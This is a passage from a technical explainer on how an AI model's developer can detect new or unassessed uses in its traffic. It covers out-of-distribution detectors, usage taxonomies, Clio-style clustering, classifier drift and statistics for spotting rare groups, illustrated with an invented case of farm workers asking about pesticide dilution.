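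This is difficult partly because the most likely inputs need not be typical. For example, if 3,072 independent values are each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density is highest where all of them are zero, yet a random sample will almost always be about 55 units from that point. The monitor would assign an extremely high likelihood to an input near the centre, even though it would be nothing like the data.

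Li and colleagues argue that even a perfect model of familiar inputs would not solve the problem. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x comes from a new source are

P(new | x) / P(familiar | x) = [p(x | new) / p(x | familiar)] × [P(new) / P(familiar)].

A likelihood model provides only p(x | familiar). In a one-dimensional example, familiar data have mean 0, new data have mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Scoring by the true density of the familiar data gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, whose mean is far below zero, gives 0.92, because it scores larger values as more unusual, and larger values are more likely to be new. A likelihood ratio with the correct density for the new data would also reach 0.92, but the developer would have to know what the new data look like.

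### What the other scores measure

Li and colleagues similarly object to scores taken from classifiers, because a classifier learns only what it needs to separate its own classes. They trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it got 95 per cent of new examples right. When they showed it dogs, Mahalanobis distance detected them with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because dogs resemble cats in the features that distinguish cats from vehicles.

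Uncertainty about an input's label is also different from uncertainty about where the input came from. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, contain several objects, and classifiers label them with high uncertainty even though they belong to the collection. Uncertainty scores separated these photographs from ones of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 models trained on ImageNet, such scores had an average FPR@95 of over 60 per cent.

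Li and colleagues found the same problem in text. They tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which was right 96 per cent of the time on familiar data. At the threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar inputs, the uncertainty scores accepted more than 95 per cent of inputs from one new dataset, SNLI, and more than 92 per cent from another, QNLI. Random scores would have accepted 95 per cent of each. But SNLI poses the same kind of question as the training data, so BART may have answered much of it correctly. The test therefore shows that the scores fail to identify inputs from other datasets, but not that they let harmful errors through.

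To find out how much information the features contain, the researchers also trained a linear classifier on familiar examples and on unfamiliar ones, which a real monitor would not have. On ImageNet and a difficult set of new classes, this classifier's AUROC was more than five percentage points short of perfect, even with the largest model they tried, which was pre-trained on internet-scale data. Real detectors did worse, largely because irrelevant features obscured the useful ones. Picking the best feature directions raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by over ten points on average, but the best directions for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others.

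### Replies and partial remedies

Several standard remedies helped less than one might hope in the same paper:

- Combining features with uncertainty improved detection for some models and datasets but not consistently.
- Bayesian methods and ensembles estimate how unsure a model is about its own parameters. That uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, although new kinds of input can still arrive.
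- An extra "anything else" class worked only for things resembling its training examples. A classifier for keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as outsiders but failed on hamsters and mice.
- Training a classifier to be uncertain on a set of outliers improved detection of most new classes. But it also cut accuracy by more than 10 per cent on altered images of familiar classes.

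The last drawback matters less for a language assistant, because the developer can train a separate detector without changing the assistant. A general-purpose embedding also reduces the problem with dogs and cats, since it has to distinguish far more than three classes. Irrelevant features are still a problem, because an embedding reflects layout, tone and length as well as subject. A pesticide question in the format of the test prompts may be closer to them than a harmless question full of typing errors.

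A detector that has seen only familiar inputs and has to flag anything else also faces theoretical limits. Whatever region of inputs it accepts, some possible new use would fall inside that region. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) derive a necessary condition for learning the task and prove that in some scenarios no method can learn it. They add that some of the conditions behind these impossibility results may not hold in practice.

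Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that several of the negative results depend on a strict definition of learning. Roughly, uniform learnability requires one amount of data to be enough in every case, while non-uniform learnability lets the amount depend on the case. Under the looser definition, these results become positive, and the paper provides algorithms for the cases where learning is possible. This is less reassuring for a developer than for researchers, because a developer may not know which case applies and so how much data is enough. A developer can reasonably claim a detection rate for the kinds of new input it has tested, such as Portuguese questions or farming questions, but not for new inputs in general.

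### From training data to assessed inputs

A large language model's training data is a poor reference for these scores because it probably already covers pesticides in Portuguese. So a score based on the assistant's own likelihood or uncertainty could also rate the farm workers' questions as ordinary. Developers often do not disclose their training data either, so a company that builds on someone else's model may be unable to make the comparison. The monitor therefore has to flag inputs unlike those that testers assessed.

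The developer can easily adapt nearest-neighbour distance to this by using assessed prompts as the reference sample. A flag then means that the tests included nothing similar, though the assistant may still handle the request well. A small distance is also weak evidence of safety. "How much cleaner do I add to 5 litres of water?" might be close to an assessed question about office supplies, even if the user is asking about an agricultural chemical.

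Long inputs need separate treatment. Some embeddings average over the tokens in a text, so 40 tokens about pesticides in a 20,000-token document make up only 0.2 per cent of the average. Splitting the document into passages would expose them but raise more false alarms. With 20 independent passages and a 5 per cent false alarm rate for each, the monitor would flag 64 per cent of ordinary documents.

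*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) tested a monitor of this kind on language models that choose from a fixed list of options, for example to route a support ticket. The models were Phi-4-mini and two versions of Qwen3, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The reference sample came from four familiar tasks, such as sorting news by topic, not from the models' original training data. For each input, the monitor averages the model's final-layer representation over the input text and computes a nearest-neighbour distance. It classes inputs beyond the 95th percentile of the reference distances as unknown.

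The detection test used streams of 200 familiar inputs followed by 200 shifted ones, with 50 streams for each kind of shifted data. One detector used CUSUM to accumulate the nearest-neighbour distances. Another used a chi-square test to compare the mix of options the model chose with the usual mix. The table gives the share of streams in which each detector raised an alarm, for the smaller and then the larger Qwen3 model.

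| Change in the stream | Nearest-neighbour distance | Mix of chosen options |
|---|---|---|
| New subject area | 97% / 98% | 97% / 94% |
| Requests that may fit none of the options | 98% / 98% | 94% / 98% |
| Familiar requests in new proportions | 0% / 0% | 95% / 99% |
| Altered list of options | 1% / 0% | 70% / 64% |
| No change (false alarms) | 6% / 5% | 6% / 10% |

The distance detector flagged new subjects within about 12 inputs and requests that may not fit within about 7, so it works quickly when inputs look different from the reference sample. It could not detect a change in proportions, because each request still resembled that sample. It also missed altered options, but only because the embedding did not include them.

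More importantly for safety, distance barely predicted whether an answer was wrong. A risk score built from distance alone ranked wrong answers above right ones with an AUROC of 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger. Scores that used the model's uncertainty about its answer reached about 0.75 and 0.80. Saeed and colleagues explain that some unfamiliar requests were easy, while the models confidently gave wrong answers to some knowledge questions that resembled the reference data. Including distance in the main risk score, as an earlier design did, increased the number of tests in which the error rate exceeded its target from 16 to 20 out of 81 for the smaller model, and from 9 to 19 for the larger.

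The energy score did worse still, with AUROCs of 0.25 and 0.20, so it tended to rank wrong answers as safer than right ones. The option scores were already normalised log-probabilities, so summing their exponentials gives only the total probability the model assigns to the listed options. A developer who borrows a score from image classifiers should check what its own model's outputs mean.

These models are small and choose from lists. The researchers also chose the final design after earlier versions failed on the same benchmark, so the results may overstate how well it works. An assistant that writes free text has no list of options to count, so detecting a change in proportions would require another method, such as a topic classifier.

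### A detector inside a safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine-learning part of an emergency brake with an OOD detector. The system, SMIRK, is a demonstrator that brakes for pedestrians and runs only in a simulator. Its operational design domain is deliberately limited to a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 km/h.

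When the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, SMIRK sends the camera image to a neural network that detects pedestrians. The image goes on to the out-of-distribution (OOD) detector only if the network finds one. This detector is an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then reconstructs it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike those the autoencoder was trained on. A set of rules then checks for physically impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air, before the car brakes.

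The hazard analysis explains this order. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the driver can still brake. If it brakes hard because it mistakes an object such as a traffic cone for a person, the driver cannot counteract it. Borg and colleagues therefore require the component to reject false detections in images that do not resemble the training data. The OOD detector supports the claim that SMIRK will not brake for false detections.

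The OOD detector cannot support the claim that SMIRK will find every pedestrian, because it receives only images in which the network has already detected someone. It can make that claim harder to support, since wrongly rejecting an image of a real person prevents the car from braking. The safety case allows the whole component to miss at most 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres, and a 5 per cent false alarm rate in the OOD detector could use up most of that allowance. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021) describes an earlier plan in which SMIRK would prompt the driver to take over when an image looked highly anomalous. The sequence Borg and colleagues describe does not include this step.

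The test data show how hard it is to define "unlike the training data". The development images contain two men, a woman and a few cylinders. The verification images include a child, a construction worker, cubes and pyramids. SMIRK should brake for the child and ignore the cube, although neither appears in the development data. The detector therefore has to respond to differences between people and objects while ignoring differences among people.

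The evidence about unfamiliar objects is also thin. The researchers simulated 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians but only 100 with other objects, all simple shapes. They used 40 of these for verification. Even if SMIRK passed all 40, and they counted as independent, its failure rate could be as high as 7 per cent, and that bound would apply only to cubes and pyramids in the simulator. Borg and colleagues list the limited validity of such negative examples among their main lessons.

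A developer can directly check any condition that an instrument can measure. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) does this for a car that parks itself. Its monitor compares measurements such as light in lux, visibility in fog in metres and rainfall in centimetres per hour with stated limits. The limits still need checking. As printed, two of the rules learned from simulations give conflicting answers about whether a car at 60 km/h in light rain is inside its domain. But an engineer can find the conflict by reading the rules, which would be much harder with an autoencoder. The developer of the office assistant can likewise check language and attached tools directly, and use nearest-neighbour distance to look for uses that nobody thought to list.

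## Sorting traffic by known categories and finding new ones

When a detector flags 50,000 prompts a day, the developer still has to work out what the users were trying to do, and can approach this in two ways. A usage taxonomy is a list of use categories fixed in advance, and a classifier assigns each conversation to one of them. In usage clustering, software groups similar conversations without such a list, and the groups are named afterwards.

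A taxonomy gives counts that the developer can compare from month to month, but the classifier has to put any new use into an existing category. Suppose 4 per cent of the invented assistant's traffic, or 40,000 conversations a day, goes into "science". If the farm workers' pesticide questions go there too, they could grow from ten a day to 1,000 while the category rose only from 4 to 4.1 per cent. Clustering might put these questions in a group of their own. But clusters change from run to run, so one may double in size because it merged with another, even if neither use grew.

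### Writing the categories with a language model

Writing a taxonomy by hand takes expert time, and the work starts again for each new purpose. In *TnT-LLM*, Wan, Safavi and colleagues (2024) had a language model do most of this work for conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's search chatbot. The model first writes a short summary of each conversation, guided by the taxonomy's purpose. It then reads the summaries in batches of 200. It drafts a list of categories from the first batch and checks the list against each later batch, noting problems and revising it. The researchers asked for 10 categories of user intent and 25 subject areas, and lightly edited the results.

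GPT-4 then labelled a larger sample of conversations with these categories. Because running GPT-4 on all traffic would be expensive, the researchers used its labels to train small classifiers that work from embeddings.

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. If two people agree on 70 per cent of conversations and would agree on 20 per cent by chance, kappa is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. Three people labelled each of 400 English conversations. The table gives the agreement on each conversation's main label. (The figures for people use a version of kappa for more than two raters.)

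| Labels compared | Intent | Subject area |
|---|---|---|
| People with one another | 0.553 | 0.624 |
| GPT-4 with the people's agreed label | 0.572 | 0.695 |

GPT-4 did about as well as a person, although comparing it with an agreed label helps its score, because such a label is steadier than any one person's. The 0.695 also needs some caution, because Wan and colleagues report that GPT-4's subject labels matched the human ones only 63.8 per cent of the time. Kappa can't exceed the raw rate of agreement, so the two figures can't describe the same comparison. When GPT-4 had to list every label that applied, it listed too many, and its kappa for an exact match on subject areas was only 0.102, compared with 0.467 among people.

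The small classifiers matched the human labels about as often as GPT-4 did, but they matched GPT-4's labels less often outside English. A subject classifier built on one embedding agreed with GPT-4 on 73 per cent of conversations in English and 67 per cent in other languages. With a different embedding, the figures were 71 and 55 per cent. People checked only English conversations, so we don't know how well GPT-4 or the small classifiers would match human labels in other languages.

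GPT-4 put fewer than 0.5 per cent of conversations in "other", which Wan and colleagues count as a good result. That result is less good for finding unassessed uses, because the taxonomy has only 25 subjects, each broad enough to include many new uses. The researchers also removed harmful and inappropriate conversations before building the taxonomy, so a safety team that adopted it would have to add categories for those.

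### OpenAI's classifiers and the changing mix of uses

OpenAI used its own categories in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). The study sampled about 1.1 million conversations from personal accounts and classified one message from each, using some of the earlier messages as context. It used five classifiers, each a language model with a written prompt. One judged whether the message was for paid work, and another assigned a topic. A third recorded whether the user wanted information, wanted something done or was expressing a view or feeling.

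The evidence that these classifiers agree with people is fairly thin. According to a critique on the blog Thoughtful Technologist, OpenAI validated them on only 149 conversations from WildChat, and the human annotators often disagreed. With a sample that small, even an agreement rate of 80 per cent would have a margin of error of about six points. WildChat may also be a poor stand-in for a company's own traffic. In 2026, outside researchers tested their questions on WildChat before applying them to conversations with Claude. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports that some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading categories on the Claude conversations.

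Still, the main change in ChatGPT use was too large to blame on a modest, steady error rate.

| Messages a day | June 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 213 million (47%) | 716 million (27%) |
| Not work | 238 million (53%) | 1,911 million (73%) |

A developer that matched its safety tests to the mix of messages in June 2024 would have made nearly half of its test prompts about work. A year later, work made up about a quarter of messages, even though the number of work messages had more than tripled. Chatterji and colleagues found that the share fell mainly because existing users changed what they asked, so a developer watching only for new users would have missed the main cause.

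The newest published results are harder to turn into a trend. A Stanford group studied about 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026 and found that in more than half, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. The Stanford finding is a good reason to doubt an assessment that assumed low-stakes use. But Anthropic's published figures from 2024 sort conversations by task, such as web development or writing, so they can't be used to measure how much the consequential share has risen. OpenAI now offers downloadable data on work and non-work use of ChatGPT, which should be easier to follow over time if the definitions stay the same.

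Comparing one company's figures with another's is even riskier. Programming accounts for 4.2 per cent of ChatGPT messages in OpenAI's study, but 33 per cent of work-related Claude conversations in an earlier study by Handa and co-authors. Chatterji and colleagues think the two products have different users. They also note that the Claude study left out conversations unrelated to any job, which makes every remaining share larger.

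### How Clio groups conversations

All of these classifiers depend on someone, or some model, having thought of the right categories. Anthropic built Clio to find uses that nobody had thought of. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, introduced the system in December 2024, and the company renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026. It works in five steps:

1. **Extract attributes.** Software counts simple things, such as the number of turns. A small language model answers questions about the rest, such as what the user is asking for. It writes at most two sentences, in English, without proper nouns.
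2. **Embed the summaries.** Another model turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers.
3. **Group them.** An algorithm called k-means sorts the summaries into k clusters.
4. **Describe each cluster.** A larger model reads 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 nearest ones outside it, then writes a name and description that fit the first set and not the second.
5. **Build a hierarchy.** The larger model proposes broader categories, removes duplicates and assigns each cluster to one of them. It repeats this until thousands of clusters sit under a few dozen headings.

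K-means starts with k points as provisional centres. It assigns each summary to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its summaries, and repeats. This reduces the total squared distance

Σ ‖zᵢ − μ_c(i)‖²,

where zᵢ is the embedding of summary i and μ_c(i) is the centre of its cluster. The result depends on k and on the starting points, which is one reason two runs give different clusters. The model can also word the same summary differently each time. Anthropic keeps its values of k secret, because they could help someone work out how much coordinated misuse would go unnoticed.

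The clusters reflect only what the summaries contain, so the choice of question in the first step matters a great deal. A question about pesticides asked in Portuguese is summarized in English, and may be grouped with questions from English-speaking gardeners. An analyst can still see the language, but only as a separate attribute. Leaving out proper nouns protects privacy but also removes product names, and whether a mixture is dangerous can depend on which products it contains.

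### How accurate the clusters are

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues used Claude to write 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 broad topics, spread evenly over 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without being given the topics. The researchers then gave it the list, and it assigned each cluster to a topic. It put 94 per cent of conversations under the right topic, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. Accuracy in Portuguese matched the average. On a second set of conversations about harmful subjects, with 18 topics, the figure was 84 per cent. The researchers attribute some of the drop to overlapping topics and some to Claude's evasiveness, which probably made the artificial conversations and the summaries worse.

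This test is much easier than finding a new use. Each of the 20 topics contained roughly a thousand conversations, and Clio had the correct list of topics for the last step. When it made up its own headings, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics under a heading that combined explaining complex topics with fixing technology. Nothing in the test was as rare as the farm workers' questions. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

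Staff also checked real conversations by hand. They judged 96 per cent of 200 summaries accurate, and most errors were in long conversations, where the summary left out some of the user's requests. On average, about 3 per cent of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that these figures apply only to topics, because the 2024 study did not validate judgements about the model's behaviour or the user's feelings. It also estimates that about 10 per cent of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, although each conversation can belong to only one cluster.

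### What clustering found

Clio found misuse that a check of individual conversations would have missed. In one large cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same subject. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together and removed them.

Tamkin and colleagues also used it to look for mistakes in the company's existing safety classifiers, on a sample of 500,000 conversations. Claude gave each conversation a concern score from 1 to 5. For each cluster, the researchers compared the average score with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71. In clusters where they disagreed, the classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with a CV, ordinary programming questions related to security, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons,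 and had often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. In a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, the classifiers flagged 31 per cent of conversations.

These are useful leads, but they do not give the classifiers' true error rates. The researchers treated Claude's concern scores as correct after finding a correlation of 0.84 with human scores on 200 conversations. Claude and the classifiers could also miss the same problems, which the comparison would not reveal.

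Anthropic says Clio's cluster names can also make minor problems sound serious, because the prompts tell the model to describe harmful behaviour specifically and to slightly prefer names that do. Legal guidance, for example, can become "uncredentialed legal advice". Asking the model to find a fault in every conversation makes this worse, because it will find one even when nothing is wrong, so the company recommends always allowing an answer such as "nothing notable".

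### A weekly routine

Anthropic recommends classifiers with fixed categories for measuring how common a use is, and clustering for understanding what each category contains. Each week, a developer can count the conversations in each fixed category to track trends, and cluster only those that the classifier put in "other" or labelled with low confidence.

Suppose the invented assistant's classifier puts 0.5 per cent of conversations in "other" and labels another 1.5 per cent with low confidence. Out of 7 million conversations a week, that leaves 140,000 to cluster. Clustering them would cost under $70 at the prices Tamkin and colleagues give for 2024, about $49 per 100,000 conversations. If 50 of the farm workers' 70 weekly conversations are in this group, they make up 1 in 2,800 of it. A random sample of the same size from all traffic would contain one or two of the farm workers' conversations.

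The other 20 are missing because a classifier can assign high confidence to inputs unlike any in its training data. The developer should therefore also cluster a small sample of the confidently labelled conversations in each category. This probably wouldn't find a group as small as the farm workers, but it could reveal a larger new use that the classifier had been placing in an existing category.

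**Matching clusters across weeks.** The names are a poor guide to whether a cluster has lasted, because the model writes new ones each time. Instead, the developer can cluster last week's conversations again along with this week's and see where they end up. For an old cluster A and a new cluster B, the overlap is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

counting only last week's conversations. If J is above 0.5, the developer treats B as the continuation of A. At that level a cluster can have only one match, because two separate clusters can't each contain more than half of the same conversations. Comparing the clusters' average embeddings would be cheaper and would not require keeping last week's conversations, but it works only while the embedding model stays the same.

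The developer also needs to measure how many clusters fail to match by chance, which it can do by clustering the same week's conversations twice with different starting points. If 30 per cent of the clusters have no match between those two runs, a similar share of unmatched clusters from one week to the next is not evidence of new uses.

The developer should set the thresholds for promoting a cluster to a category beforehand, though they are matters of judgement. For example, it might promote a cluster that has lasted three weeks and contains at least 200 conversations a week, provided that someone reads 30 of them and finds that at least 25 concern the same use. If a cluster is on an untested subject where a bad answer could injure someone, it should need to pass only the reading check, without meeting the duration and volume thresholds.

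Requiring a minimum number of accounts as well would be a mistake. Clio applies such a minimum in its research runs to protect privacy, but the farm workers all reach the assistant through one app's account, so the rule would exclude them no matter how many there were. Anthropic drops the requirement when it uses Clio for safety investigations.

### The pesticide questions, week by week

In the first week, the software puts 40 of the farm workers' conversations in a cluster with 60 from home gardeners and names it "Advise on garden chemicals". Nobody looks at the cluster closely. The farm workers' other ten conversations are scattered.

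In the second week, the developer clusters both weeks' conversations together, and the old cluster splits. One new cluster contains 58 of the old cluster's 100 conversations and six others from the first week. Its overlap with the old cluster is 58/(100 + 64 − 58), or 0.55, so it counts as the continuation. Another contains the old cluster's 40 conversations from farm workers, four others from the first week and 50 from farm workers in the second week. Its overlap is 40/(100 + 44 − 40), or 0.38, so it counts as new.

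The model names the new cluster "Advise on mixing agricultural pesticides". A member of the safety team reads 30 of the conversations, finds that 28 fit, and promotes the cluster to a category at once because a wrong dilution could injure someone. The developer writes a definition, tests the classifier on conversations that people have labelled, and applies the new category to stored traffic from before the promotion. Without that last step, a chart would wrongly show requests for pesticide advice starting on the day the category was added.

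The developer's limit of 50 conversations a week on an untested, dangerous topic can now work. Before, the topic classifier had no category for this topic, so it could not count those conversations. The separate limit on Portuguese conversations would have prompted a review sooner, but not if the farm workers had written in English.

### When the classifier changes

Adding a category also changes the counts of the old ones. If half of the pesticide questions used to go under "science", that category loses them the day pesticides become a separate category, even though people are asking the same things. The effect is tiny here, but splitting a large category such as programming could abruptly change several charts at once. The developer can avoid this by making each new category part of an old one, so that it can still add up the old totals.

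A change to the classifier itself is harder to notice. Let π be the true share of a use, s the share of those conversations that the classifier recognises, and f the share of other conversations that it wrongly includes. The share it reports is

πs + (1 − π)f.

Suppose 10 per cent of conversations are about spreadsheets. If the old classifier correctly labels 90 per cent of them (s = 0.90) and mislabels 2 per cent of other conversations as spreadsheet use (f = 0.02), it reports 10.8 per cent. A new version with s = 0.95 and f = 0.05 reports 14 per cent. Reported spreadsheet use rises by almost a third, although actual use has not changed.

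A new model, a reworded prompt or a different order of categories could each have this effect. Tamkin and colleagues planned to keep moving Clio to the latest Claude models, which probably improves its summaries but makes them harder to compare with earlier ones. Wording alone can also distort results. When Anthropic reviewed the output of a 2026 study by Oxford researchers, it removed all answers to one question because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading clusters.

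The developer can separate the two kinds of change by keeping a fixed sample of old conversations and scoring it with both versions of the classifier. The conversations are the same, so any difference comes from the classifier. Suppose the old version labels 216 of 2,000 conversations as spreadsheet questions and the new one labels 280, having added 100 and dropped 36. Changing the classifier then accounts for a rise of 3.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.1 points.

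If the true share rises to 15 per cent in the same month, the new version reports 18.5 per cent and the chart shows a rise of 7.7 points. Subtracting the 3.2 leaves 4.5, close to the real change of five. If the developer knows s and f from human labels, it can correct the figure exactly, since π = (0.185 − 0.05)/(0.95 − 0.05) = 0.15.

The developer should score the frozen sample every week, even if the developer has changed nothing, because a classifier that runs on another company's model may change without notice. Many of the endpoints that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues tracked appear to have changed this way. Scoring the sample twice on the same day shows how much the labels vary by chance. If privacy rules require the developer to delete old conversations, it can use a public set such as WildChat instead, though a classifier may behave differently on that set than on the developer's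 own traffic.

A frozen sample also can't show how a new classifier handles kinds of conversation missing from the sample. If the sample contains only English and the new version is better at Portuguese, the two versions may give identical results on it. On live traffic, the new version would move Portuguese questions out of "other" and into named subjects, and several new uses would seem to appear in the same week. The developer can catch this by running both versions on live traffic for a few weeks before retiring the old one.

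## Finding a small new group within very large traffic

Fixed categories and clusters both work poorly when a new use is very rare. If a group accounts for a fraction p of conversations, the chance that a random sample of n conversations includes none of its members is (1 − p)^n. A developer that wants a 95 per cent chance of including at least one member therefore needs a sample of about 3/p conversations. For the farm workers, at 1 in 100,000, that is 300,000 conversations. Someone who read two a minute for eight hours a day would need about 312 working days to read them all.

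Estimating the group's prevalence takes a larger sample than finding one member. A count of c has a random error of about √c, so the developer needs about 100 members to estimate the prevalence to within 20 per cent. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, that requires searching ten million conversations, or ten days of the assistant's entire traffic. Only software can process that many conversations, and it will misclassify some of them.

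### When most flags are wrong

Suppose the developer's pesticide classifier catches 90 per cent of pesticide conversations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of all others. With a million conversations a day, it produces these flags:

| Prevalence | Pesticide conversations a day | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
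| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |

At 1 in 10,000, a reviewer would read 112 flagged conversations on average for each one about pesticides.

The developer could instead watch for a rise in the daily total of flags, but this would take weeks to reveal the group. If the farm workers' share of conversations grows from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, they add 90 conversations and about 80 flags a day (90 × (0.90 − 0.01)). The daily total also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 100. Over n days, the extra flags add up to 80n, while the standard deviation grows to only 100√n, so the expected rise reaches three standard deviations after about 14 days. At that point, the total has a 50 per cent chance of exceeding a limit set at three standard deviations. A 90 per cent chance would take about four weeks.

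Growth to 1 in 1,000 is much easier to see. It adds about 880 flags a day, almost nine standard deviations, so it shows up on the first day.

These waiting times assume that the false positive rate never changes. If it drifted from 1 per cent to 1.008 per cent, it would add 80 flags a day, the same number as the farm workers. Waiting longer would not help to tell the two apart, because the extra false flags accumulate as fast as real ones. This drift could easily happen without any change to the classifier. If the classifier wrongly flags 40 per cent of home gardeners' questions, 200 more of those questions a day in spring would add 80 flags. A 0.8 per cent rise in total traffic would also add 80, although the developer can rule that out by tracking the share of conversations flagged instead of the number.

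The developer also could not check for so small a drift by hand. People would have to label about six million conversations to measure the false positive rate with a standard error of 0.004 percentage points, half the size of the drift. A frozen sample of old conversations can reveal a change in the classifier, but it does not include conversations with this spring's gardeners. In practice, a two-week rise of 80 flags a day on this classifier is not evidence of a new use.

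### A second classifier on the flagged conversations

A slower, more accurate classifier might be too expensive to run on a million conversations a day but not on the 10,000 that the first one flags. Suppose it also catches 90 per cent of the pesticide conversations it receives and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. If pesticide conversations are 1 in 10,000 of all traffic, this leaves 81 correct flags and 100 false ones a day, so 45 per cent are correct. Growth from 1 in 100,000 to that level adds 73 flags a day. Random variation is only about 10, so the developer can see the growth within a day.

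This calculation is too optimistic, because the two classifiers will tend to make the same mistakes. The conversations that the first one wrongly flagged, such as questions about weedkiller for a patio, are the hardest to tell from real cases. If the second classifier also wrongly flags 20 per cent of them, 2,000 false flags remain and only 4 per cent of flags are correct. The rise would still reach three standard deviations in three or four days. The developer therefore has to measure the second classifier's error rate on conversations that the first has flagged, since its error rate on ordinary traffic will be much lower.

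The second stage can also be clustering. Before the 2024 US elections, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude pick out conversations about US politics and voting, then ran Clio on those alone. Staff reviewed the clusters and removed some accounts. Most of the election-related activity they removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules forbid. Filtering first makes a rare use a larger share of the conversations being clustered, but someone has to know the broad subject beforehand.

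### Sampling where the group is concentrated

In stratified sampling, the developer divides traffic into groups, or strata, and samples each separately. The language identifier labels about 20 of the assistant's daily conversations as Portuguese, of which ten are from farm workers and ten are mislabelled. Reading five of these gives a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one from a farm worker. Random sampling from all traffic would require reading 300,000 conversations for a similar chance.

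Sampling new accounts separately is also useful. If 300 API accounts opened this month, including the one for the farm workers' app, reading ten conversations from each is certain to include some from the app. A random sample of the same size, 3,000 conversations, would have a 3 per cent chance of including one. Sampling by country is less reliable for API traffic, because the requests may come from wherever the app company rents its servers.

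The developer has to weight the results by the size of each stratum. Say it reads all 20 "Portuguese" conversations and 3,000 random ones from the rest, and finds ten about pesticides. The raw share is 0.33 per cent, about 330 times the true figure. The correct estimate is

p = Σ W_h p_h,

where W_h is a stratum's share of traffic and p_h is the share of its sample that belongs to the group. Here that gives 0.00002 × 0.5, or 1 in 100,000.

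Even if none of the other 3,000 sampled conversations is about pesticides, up to 1 in 1,000 of the conversations they were drawn from could be, which would be 1,000 a day. Stratified sampling helps only if the developer divides the traffic in a way that separates the new group from everyone else.

### Growth rates and bursts

A new use can grow quickly while it still makes up a negligible share of traffic. If the farm workers' 70 conversations a week doubled every week, they would take ten weeks to reach 1 per cent of traffic, but a rule based on growth could raise an alarm in the second week. The logarithm of the ratio between counts of 140 and 70 is 0.69, with a standard error of √(1/70 + 1/140), or 0.15. An increase this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

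With smaller counts, growth rates are mostly noise. A cluster with a steady average of five conversations a week still has about an 18 per cent chance of at least doubling from one week to the next. Among 10,000 such clusters, about 1,800 would appear to at least double in any given week. Clio's interface can colour clusters by growth rate, which is useful for browsing, but an alarm needs a minimum count or a test like the one above.

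Burst detection looks for a period when a count runs at a higher rate than usual. One way to do it is with the general form of CUSUM that Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, set out:

W_n = max{0, W_{n−1} + log[f₁(x_n)/f₀(x_n)]}.

Here f₀ and f₁ are the probabilities of the day's observation before and after a change. If the daily count is random with average λ, and a burst would multiply that average by k, then a day with count x adds x ln k − (k − 1)λ to the sum. Suppose a radio programme mentions the farm workers' app, and their daily conversations rise from ten to 30. With λ = 10 and k = 3, an ordinary day with ten conversations subtracts about 9 from the sum, and a day with 30 adds about 13.

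A threshold of ln γ guarantees an average of at least γ days between false alarms. For 1,000 days the threshold is 6.9, so the monitor would usually detect this burst on the first day. Halme and Koivunen also give the best average delay that any method can achieve as γ becomes large. It is approximately

(ln γ)/I,

where I is the average evidence per day after the change. For a normally distributed count that rises by δ standard deviations, I is δ²/2, so halving the rise quadruples the delay.

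All of this requires a count with few false positives. The same burst would add 18 flags a day to the roughly 10,000 in the first pesticide classifier's raw output, so no burst detector could find it quickly.

### Subset scanning

A new group often stands out only in a combination of attributes, such as Portuguese, a recently opened account and chemistry. Subset scanning searches these combinations for the one whose count most exceeds its expected value. If a subset S has C conversations and past traffic predicts B, a common score is

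F(S) = C ln(C/B) − (C − B), for C > B.

Suppose the developer expects two conversations a week with the combination above and gets 70. The score for that combination is 181, whereas 70 extra conversations on top of the assistant's total traffic of seven million give a score of 0.00035.

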